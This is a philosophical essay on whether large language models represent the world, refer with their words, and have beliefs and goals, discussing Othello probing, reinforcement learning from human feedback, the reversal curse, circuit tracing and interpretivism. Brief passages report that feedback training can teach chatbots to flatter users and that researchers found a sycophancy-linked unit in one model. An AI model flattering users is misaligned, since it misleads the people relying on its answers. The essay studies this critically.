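A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space, sits in one layer, and stays the same across contexts. Other researchers dispute these assumptions, and some features may have no single representation.

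### A model that plays Othello

In the best-known experiment on these questions, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, but the transcript lists only the squares on which players moved, as in "F5 D6 C3".

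The model had eight layers, each with vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a move is possible. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. In one version, a program generated the training games by choosing randomly among the legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the model nearly always predicted legal moves. Memory alone can't explain this, because there are far too many possible games. Goldstein and Levinstein add that when the researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training, the model did equally well on games with that opening.

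The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But perhaps the activations recorded only the list of moves, and the probes had learned to compute the board position from that list.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations. As a simplified example, suppose that one number in the vector is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. The researchers give the model a series of moves that leaves the square black, change the 1 to −1, and let the remaining layers run. In the actual experiment, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. So the model used the information, and its altered activations misrepresented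 the game in the transcript. These results satisfy all three of Harding's conditions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a simpler, linear probe can read the board if its labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white". The transcripts never mention colour and would be the same if the black and white discs changed places, so nothing in the model's training could make one of its states mean "black" as opposed to "belonging to whoever moved first".

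*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to several other language models and uses new probing methods. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues found, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, that models which pass the usual tests in games, navigation and logic puzzles can still have internal models that are only partly coherent.

The Othello model may represent a board, or only a complicated property of the transcript. Given the rules, the moves fully determine the position, so information about one is information about the other. When a program generates the games, there are no physical discs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that games have "worlds" of their own, whose pieces and positions aren't parts of language. But Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which permits some sequences and forbids others. The experiment is therefore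 much better evidence that a model can build and use an internal representation than that it can represent anything outside its text.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's verdicts

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from theories of representation and argue that language models can meet all of them.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes read the Othello board from activations |
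| States cause behaviour | Altering the board state changes the predicted moves |
| States interact as in ordinary reasoning | GPT-4 judges what counts as a mop or a pencil much as people do |
| The structure of the states matches the world | GPT-3 can relate colour words to positions in a colour space |
| A process of selection shaped the states | Training keeps weights that reduce errors |

The first two verdicts on the Othello model seem correct, subject to the doubt about what the model's world is. The third is less secure. In the study of mops and pencils, people and GPT-4 read stories that varied an object's shape, its history and how someone used it. Shape and use affected GPT-4's judgements more than the maker's purpose did, as a theory of human concepts predicts. But the researchers had only GPT-4's answers as evidence, and they didn't conclude that it had a causal model of artefacts.

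On the fourth condition, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue in each. Even when the examples were all shades of red, GPT-3 could give suitable numbers for blues. Similarly, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover a recognizable map of the world from the activations of Llama 2, which had learned only from text.

These results are striking, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it is easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure alone wouldn't settle what a state refers to. GPT-3, for instance, learned to describe positions on a grid from a few examples, and could also do so when the researchers rotated the directions. If the same structure fits both arrangements, it can't by itself make one of GPT-3's states mean "left" rather than "up".

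The evidence also comes from different models. The evidence for an Othello board comes from a small model, for colours from GPT-3, and for a map from Llama 2. To establish that a state represents cows, one would have to show that a single state in one model meets each condition with the same content. The content could differ between conditions if, for example, the state carried information mainly about text but its structure matched something in the world.

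### What next-word training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. Training adjusts a model's weights to make its predictions more accurate, so weights that reduce errors persist, as useful traits do. Unlike mutations, these adjustments aren't random, but the difference hardly matters because many teleosemanticists already accept that learning can create functions.

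It is harder to say which functions training creates. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from any *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing so. A model succeeds at its proximate function when its prediction matches the text. If a training text repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, for example, the model makes a smaller error by predicting the myth than by predicting the truth.

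Neander's theory then seems to support the view that R represents the text. Selection favoured the toad's visual system for responding to light because this was a way of responding to worms. Next-word training reverses this order, because any response to cows is useful only as a way of predicting words. Millikan's method gives a similar result. The later layers use R to make certain words more probable, and this helped in training only when those words came next.

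Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. A model that represents some physics should predict a physics textbook better than one that doesn't. Shea's theory gives this reply some support, since it assigns the contents that explain a system's success. Thousands of texts about journeys, borders and climates depend on where cities are, so a state that tracks their locations could help a model predict all of them. This is a fairly good case that models represent geography, but the case is much weaker for the cow in a particular field, because the model has only one writer's report of the cow and no further text to predict that depends on it.

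### Training on approval and on success

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt by norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that predicts how people would rank any answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well.

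Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training supplies a function that involves the world. Whether an answer is true depends on the facts, so a chatbot rewarded in training for true answers acquires the ultimate function of producing them. When it gives a false answer, it fails at this function and so misrepresents. It can have the function even if it is usually wrong, just as a nervous animal's danger signal keeps its function despite frequent false alarms. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires both that a model's states have suitable causal and informational relations to the world and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

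But people rank answers by their own beliefs. If the people doing the ranking accept the myth about the Great Wall, training rewards the chatbot for repeating it. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe this stage as training models "to tell people what they want to hear". The distance problem thus arises again for functions, because the chatbot's score depends on people's opinions, which in turn depend partly on the facts. Tracking the facts is useful in training only as a means to a high score.

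Coelho Mollo and Millière could appeal to the developers, who want high scores because they want true answers. The developers' choices may give the system its function, as they would with other artefacts. The chatbot's contents would then depend on the developers' intentions, just as a child's concept of a cow would depend on her teacher's. That is acceptable if the aim is only to explain how models get content in a world that already has human thinkers. Coelho Mollo and Millière do say the issue is whether a model's states have meaning of their own, not whether people helped give them that meaning.

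Even if a chatbot's answers have the function of being true, it doesn't follow that its inner state R has the function of carrying information about cows. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states persist through the later training because the information they carry helps to produce true answers. Recent selection maintains old traits in a similar way. To show that R persisted for this reason, researchers would have to study it before and after this training and find out why it survived.

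Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, objects that engineers also select the inner states of a simple automatic controller because they guide successful behaviour. Teleosemanticists can accept this, since their theories allow even a thermostat's strip to be right or wrong about the temperature. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding them. That seems right, and it limits what their conclusion could show about minds. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

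Some training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as when developers reward a model because a program it wrote passes a set of tests. A state that tracks what a line of code does is then useful because of what the code does, so even Neander's condition favours a content outside the model's own text. But this argument applies only where something other than human judgement checks the result, and computers can't check most claims about cows this way.

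### Cameras, robots and tools

Many current models accept images as well as text. A photograph of a cow depends on the cow whatever the photographer believes, so information about cows can reach these models without passing through anyone's beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think the objection that language models lack sensory input is fragile, because models of the same general design can place a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in a shared vector space.

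Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree that images are enough. CLIP, one of their examples, learned to match pictures with captions. If someone had captioned a picture of a mule "horse", CLIP's training would have rewarded it for matching the two. They also imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. The model would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but its proximate function would still be to predict recordings.

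Some robotic systems offer a better case, but one called SayCan does not. Its language model breaks the request "bring me an apple" into steps, which a robot carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so they can't give its states new functions. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with recent "vision-language-action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with bodily states and movements. They argue that some of these models' inner states persist because those states help the robot act successfully.

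If training rewards a robot for lifting a cup, responding to a pattern of pixels is useful as a way of responding to the cup. By Neander's condition, the cup is then the content of the robot's internal state. That state could belong to a perceptual first tier like the one Williams builds his theory on. But if training only rewards the robot for matching a human operator's recorded movements, its success depends on the recording, and the cup is again one step too far removed to be the content.

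A language model that consults a weather service receives text that depends on today's temperature, unlike any text it was trained on. But "12°C" is about temperature only for a system that already connects the expression with temperature, which makes tools less like senses. Tool use also makes it unclear what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the language model, a planning component, or the whole system of model, memory and tools over time.

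If developers reward a system for completing tasks on a computer, its states may come to represent files and error messages for much the same reason that a robot's states may represent cups. These representations would form a kind of first tier, but it would lack most of the concepts on Chalmers's list, such as colour. On the account Chalmers prefers, basic concepts depend on acquaintance, so even a robot with a camera would gain these concepts from it only if the robot were conscious.

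Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of these systems may be partly or wholly alien, grouping things by what matters for prediction or reward rather than as people do. A state might represent cows together with whatever else tends to matter in the same tasks. A probe with the labels "cow" and "not a cow" could still classify inputs almost perfectly from that state if the test rarely included the other things.

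## Inferential role and the reference of a language model's words

A language model's states may respond mostly to text, but an inferentialist is interested in how the model uses them. Text should be useful for training a model to draw inferences, because people write down many of their own. But Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text alone can teach a system what words mean.

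### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller use *form* to mean the marks, sounds or gestures of a language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a request to open a window in the room. A system trained just to predict strings receives only the expressions, so it can't learn which i goes with which e.

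Their octopus, which taps the castaways' telegraph cable, is in this position. It knows which words tend to occur near "coconut", but it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When one castaway describes her catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply had followed similar messages. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller gave a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

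Current chatbots give much more sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument, because developers now train chatbots on more than form. Bender and Koller exempt, for instance, systems that learn from text paired with photographs. They also concede that a collection of computer programs may include tests that show what the programs do, although they think a learner could use the tests only if someone had equipped it to interpret them. But even for a system that learns only from text, their argument has the weakness of assuming that meaning is a relation between language and something else, which many inferentialists would dispute.

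### Stamps and apples

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this assumption. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such accordion exists, and a treaty remains valid if someone destroys the paper it is written on. Few people have considered stamps made of glass or stamps too small to see, but anyone can tell that these things would be stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept STAMP gets its meaning mainly from its relations to concepts like PAYMENT and LETTER. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not for others.

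They think a model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. In the same way, one can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them. Whether a particular model has learned the relations depends on how its internal states affect one another, and the fact that it was trained to predict words doesn't settle the question.

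The stamp example shows that people can extend a concept to cases they have never met, but not that relations among concepts are enough for meaning. A glass stamp counts as a stamp only because PAYMENT and LETTER already apply to payments and letters. "Aphid-sized accordion" likewise depends on words for things that exist. Neither example explains how a system's concepts could come to apply to things if none of them already did.

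Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than truth-conditional theories do. A model learns to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" without being given rules of logic, by training on texts in which people make such inferences. Sellars called these material inferences. The model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and nothing in the text marks only the first as true by meaning. Arai and Tsugawa think this weakens Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows, which relies on distinguishing sentences that are true by meaning from those that aren't. However, a child may learn both sentences from the same teacher, and that wouldn't show that they have the same status. If they do have the same status, holism is a problem again, because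 any training that changes the inferences a model draws about brown cows also changes its concept of a cow.

Arai and Tsugawa also imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training texts with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably repeat the new claim, and they take this as evidence that models don't represent the world. But someone brought up on books with the same mistake would still have a belief about apples, though a false one.

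### Moving the Eiffel Tower

An inferentialist who wants to credit a model with concepts has to show that it makes the right inferences. Correct answers are weak evidence of this, because the question and its answer may have appeared together in the training data. A better test is to change one premise and see which conclusions change with it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The edit carried over to differently worded prompts about the tower, but it worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues explain that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel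 Tower was in Rome would presumably mention it when asked about Rome's landmarks.

Ordinary training has a similar limitation, which Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong and colleagues named the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", and the models almost always failed when a question gave B and asked for A. Real facts showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but was much worse at naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes one suggested cause. When a model learns to predict B from A, the words of B aren't yet part of its input, so training doesn't adjust how the model processes them.

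"A is B" describes these cases only roughly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states the task more exactly. A model is trained on a fact ARB and must then predict A from B under the inverse relation R⁻¹. If R is "has as mother", R⁻¹ is "is the mother of". Simply swapping A and B can give an invalid inference, such as from "Every cow is a mammal" to "Every mammal is a cow", so a model that always swapped them would reason badly.

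Results from 2026 suggest that the failure depends on training and isn't a fixed limit of the design. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on facts in one direction, and it answered almost none of the reversed questions. With a different recipe for the training data, its success rate rose to 50 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a person who understood and remembered the facts would do better.

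An inferentialist can credit a model that fails this test with the concept MOTHER, even though the inference from "Mary is Tom's mother" to "Tom is Mary's child" is surely central to that concept. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. The failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from training, so it looks more like a problem of memory than of inference. People have a milder version of it, as when someone learning French recognizes a word at once but can't produce it when she hears the English. Still, what the model has learned about Tom plays a smaller part in its processing than the same belief would in a person's thinking.

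### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers have also looked for inferences inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have reached the correct answer, Austin, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have associated "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin".

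The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of units that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features affected which. Although the prompt didn't mention Texas, features connected with Texas became active and, together with features for capitals, made "Austin" more probable. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

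This is good evidence of a two-step inference. The Texas features are the effect of one step and the cause of the next, and replacing them changes the conclusion as it should. The trace also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly relying on association. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result shows that one model drew one kind of inference internally, but not that it produces all its answers this way.

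It also counts against the common view that models store only token statistics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, compare a model with a New Yorker who explains how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. They say the New Yorker recalls which train stops where, while the model recalls only how likely certain tokens are to occur together. But a state that stands for no word in the prompt, and can take part in the same inference about a different city, is more than a record of which tokens occur together, whether or not it is about Texas.

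### The same inferences about Oakland

Suppose we reinterpret the model's states so that DALLAS refers to Oakland, TEXAS to California and AUSTIN to Sacramento, and vice versa. DALLAS IS IN TEXAS remains true because Oakland is in California, and AUSTIN IS THE CAPITAL OF TEXAS remains true because Sacramento is the capital of California. The two-step inference is as good as before, but it is now about California.

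More text would rule out this simple exchange, because TEXAS IS LARGER THAN CALIFORNIA is true on the usual interpretation and false on the new one. But we can reinterpret LARGER too, as with the predicates in the example of Rosa, Sam and Tina, and then no inference or truth value distinguishes the interpretations. Chalmers rules out such permutations by appealing to basic concepts that already refer to things in the world. A model that has received only text has no obvious source of such concepts.

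Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a language, English\*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English\* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, provided the statistics of the text were the same. The statistics could be the same if the meanings were permuted so that every sentence kept its truth value, because honest speakers of English\* could then write exactly the books that English speakers write.

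This problem affects even logical words. Piantadosi and Hill say that AND means conjunction if it combines with other symbols, such as TRUE and FALSE, in the right way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern, since its output is "on" only if both inputs are on. But the pattern doesn't make "on" mean "true". If we read "on" as "false" and "off" as "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or". The derivation of AND's truth table from its rules likewise assumed that P and Q were already true or false. Inference can fix what a model means by "and" only if something else gives the model's sentences truth-conditions.

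### Borrowed reference

People also use many words without any first-hand connection with the things they refer to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) gives the example of Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article that says Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved this, so what Luke writes is false. But it is still a claim about Peano, although Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead.

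Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the history of the word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. If ants traced the same sentence in sand, their pattern would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history. A language model's training text has one, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this answers the argument that form alone can't determine reference. The words were already connected with things when the model received them, whether or not the model can detect the connection.

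This explanation also covers the permutation. "Texas" refers to Texas because people who have been there, or made maps of it, use the word for that place. A model trained on English\* would have the same weights, but its words would refer to other things, as Twin Oscar's words do on Putnam's view.

Grindrod (2024) develops the idea in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, using a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The *producers* of a naming practice can recognize the thing named and add new information about it. The *consumers* only pick up information already in circulation, as everyone now does with Aristotle, but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod classifies language models as consumers because they store much of the information associated with a name and can rephrase it or expand on it. If so, Bender and Koller are right that models lack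 an important part of linguistic practice, but wrong that this makes the models' words meaningless.

Grindrod gets a similar result from Millikan's theory of language. A word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond to it in a certain way. Producing that response is the word's function, and a new use inherits the function if it helps to explain why someone or something reproduced the word. The function doesn't help to explain the ants' pattern, but it may help to explain a model's output, since the model has analysed the conditions under which people use the word. A program that chooses each word based only on the previous one probably captures too little about those conditions for its words to inherit the function.

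These are theories of what *words* mean, and Grindrod applies them partly because he doubts that a model's internal states have contents. He argues that a model could learn to predict sentences in an artificial language that had no interpretation, and that it would be odd if a little further training determined whether the model's states had contents. If he is right, a model can write a meaningful sentence about Texas without having any thoughts about Texas. Williams, who derives the content of language from the content of thought, can accept this if the thoughts belong to the people whose words the model learned.

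The difficulty is that models also introduce new names. Suppose a model writes a program, names one of its files "harvest_totals", and then refers to the file by that name. Nobody had used the name before, so its reference can't be inherited from earlier use. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. One could say that the name refers by a general convention about naming files, but if a person had named the file, we would also say that they decided what to call it.

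### Does a model intend to defer?

Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this account of names, added the condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to refer to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly warns against making it too easy to belong to a linguistic community, since Putnam also required speakers to have certain intentions. Burge's patient met this condition, because he accepted his doctor's correction about arthritis.

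Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such intention may be necessary, but it can't be demanding, since small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model can have such an undemanding intention. They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. That seems right, and it shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But when Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", we assume that he wants to get out, so a sceptic about the intentions of language models can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still doubt that a model does.

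Hattiangadi and Schoubye are such sceptics, and they begin with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what she said is still false, because she meant the animal. On their view, if a model writes the same sentence with no intention, nothing settles which kind of bat the sentence is about, and readers merely pretend that a competent speaker wrote it.

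They require only that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them explains why she said "bat". She doesn't have to think about her intention. They say a model couldn't meet even this condition, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in either sense. For the same reason, they say, it couldn't distinguish the millions of people called Muhammad. But the vector is the same only at the start of processing, before later layers adjust it to the surrounding text. If a model is in one state when a text is about caves and another when it is about cricket, and the first state leads it to write "bat", it has something very like Sita's two concepts.

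Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these states aren't concepts because they represent only patterns of tokens, not animals or cricket bats. That would be a reasonable reply, but their argument would then depend on a view about what the model's internal states represent, and no longer on the need for intentions. Anyone who thinks those states can represent animals will reject that view.

### What a model can be held to

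For Brandom, a speaker's claims have content because of the commitments she undertakes by making them, so the important question is whether a model can undertake any. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that human feedback supplies the norms. Developers train the reward model, which predicts people's rankings, by making the following quantity small, on average over all the pairs of answers that people have ranked:

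−ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce it. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback with the sanctions by which a community enforces its norms.

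The comparison is imperfect because only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The feedback ranks answers without marking any as correct, and people can rank two false answers as easily as two true ones. Brandom himself insists on distinguishing what people do from what they ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a practice can look like a set of norms to its participants and a set of dispositions to an outside observer. Even if that is so, they would still have to show that the model is a participant.

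A participant who claims that Mary is Tom's mother is also committed to the claim that Tom is Mary's child, whether or not she notices. The reversal failure therefore matters less on Brandom's theory than on one based on dispositions. A model that named Mary as Tom's mother but couldn't name Tom as Mary's child would be failing to acknowledge a commitment, as people often do. When someone pointed this out, it would still have to accept the consequence or withdraw the claim. Current chatbots can usually do this within a conversation. They can also distinguish their own claims from a user's, as Tom did when he reported Mary's belief about the author of *De Anima*.

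Language models are less reliable from one conversation to the next. They usually choose each word partly at random, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the same question can therefore receive inconsistent answers. If a chatbot tells one user that a drug is safe in pregnancy and tells another that it isn't, it is hard to say which claim the model is committed to. People contradict themselves too, but we can remind a person of what she said last week and expect her to address the contradiction. A chatbot that keeps no record of the earlier conversation has only the user's report of what it said.

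It is also unclear who holds the commitment. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund. The customer will demand the money from the airline, and nobody will think the chatbot owes it. The chatbot is more like a printed notice than an employee, who could at least be blamed for making a promise without authority. Commitments to factual claims are easier to honour than promises, so a model might be able to commit itself to a claim even if it can't make a promise. It would only need to be able to defend or withdraw what it has said, and other people would need to hold it responsible for doing so.

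Even this wouldn't give a text-only model everything Brandom asks for. His theory counts the circumstances in which people properly apply a word, including what they perceive, as part of its content. Arai and Tsugawa accept that text-only models fit only "hyper-inferentialism", a more extreme view that leaves out perception and that Brandom doesn't hold. A model that also receives images comes closer to what he asks for, since it can go from a picture of a ripe tomato to "That's red" and then infer "It's ripe", which the parrot couldn't do.

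## Interpreting a language model's beliefs and desires

A user may explain a chatbot's recommendation of an early train by saying that the chatbot thinks she has a meeting at nine and wants her to arrive on time. For an interpretivist, this explanation could be literally true, because the chatbot has that belief and that desire if the best rationalizing interpretation of it includes them.

Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person, Karl, determine what he believes and desires. Chalmers restates the problem for machines, asking how to work out a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Researchers can know nearly all of these facts, though nobody could collect the corresponding facts about Karl's brain.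 They can also find out what the network would do with a different input.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a *thought logging* system, which would take these facts as input and list the machine's attitudes over time. Part of the log for a chess program might read:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
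- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: the queen moves to f8.

A credence is a degree of belief, here 80 per cent. The log has to record propositions rather than separate concepts, because a system in which the concepts KILL and HUMANS are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition. If a bank's system represents that a certain group is often denied loans, it might believe this or have it as a goal.

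A complete log of a system's attitudes would be endless, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, which a network encodes in its activations, or only the attitudes that meet some criterion. Ideally, the log would also record the system's reasons.

Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But training a probe requires knowing the right answers in advance, and nobody has a list of a model's goals. Another study found a unit that is active when Claude 3 Sonnet is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that sycophancy may be only a trait, since someone can flatter people without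 having flattery as a goal.

### Attitudes without minds

Many people doubt that language models have minds, and so doubt that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing *generalized propositional attitudes*, which don't require a mind. A thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. These attitudes also include states that aren't sentence-like, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. Chalmers still expects them to obey a version of the principle connecting belief, desire and action, on which a system with a goal tends to do what it represents as a way of achieving that goal.

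In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk for the Simons Foundation, Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers thinks such disputes are partly verbal, because several notions are close to the ordinary notion of belief. The distinction matters to the theory of content, though it makes little difference to someone who only wants to predict a chess move. A giant look-up table that behaved like Karl would have all of Karl's quasi-beliefs, but Williams would deny that it had Karl's beliefs.

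### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into a view they call *bibliotechnism*, on which models, unlike librarians, have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald first defend bibliotechnism against the objection that language models write new sentences. A simple program might take a sentence from its data and replace each name with another, so that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" becomes "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful. Its words get their meanings from the people who wrote the data, and its structure comes from the original sentence. A program that chose single words at random might produce the same sentence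 by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence as a whole would then mean nothing. They argue that language models are more like the first program, because their output depends on the training text being intelligible.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. A bibliotechnist might say that some human's intentions connect the name with him, but Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each candidate:

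- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Models without this training could probably do the task too.
- **The model's creators.** One team might build a model to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred.
- **The user.** A random process could have produced the prompt, and the name would still seem to refer.
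- **The reader.** If readers' understanding were enough, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and which croaked only before rain, would be speaking English.

The reply about the user is less convincing than the others. If a random string of words has no meaning as a whole, as Lederman and Mahowald say, the random prompt isn't a request to name anybody. A bibliotechnist could therefore deny that the answer refers to Robespierre. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny it even with a human user, because they think models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

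If GPT-4 intended to use the name for Robespierre, the standard theory of naming applies and there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald say that an interpretivist can accept this explanation if attributing attitudes to the model explains its behaviour well. They say a good explanation should be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. For example, "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall.

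Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu holds office hours and reads French. An explanation of these answers in terms of the model's weights would be accurate but extremely hard to use. We can easily make much the same predictions by supposing that the model believes Lu is a history professor. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it is still useful, because we can then predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if it gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question, an interpretivist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

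The third test makes belief depend partly on what is easy for an interpreter. If researchers invented a tool that quickly predicted a model's answers from its weights, the model might stop having beliefs even though nothing about it had changed. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect this to happen, because they think explanations based on the network's internals will remain about as hard to use as neuroscientific explanations of human behaviour. They may be right, but a theory of belief would be better if it didn't depend on this prediction.

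### What could a chatbot want?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a version of interpretivism from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. To apply this to a chatbot, we need to know what its actions are.

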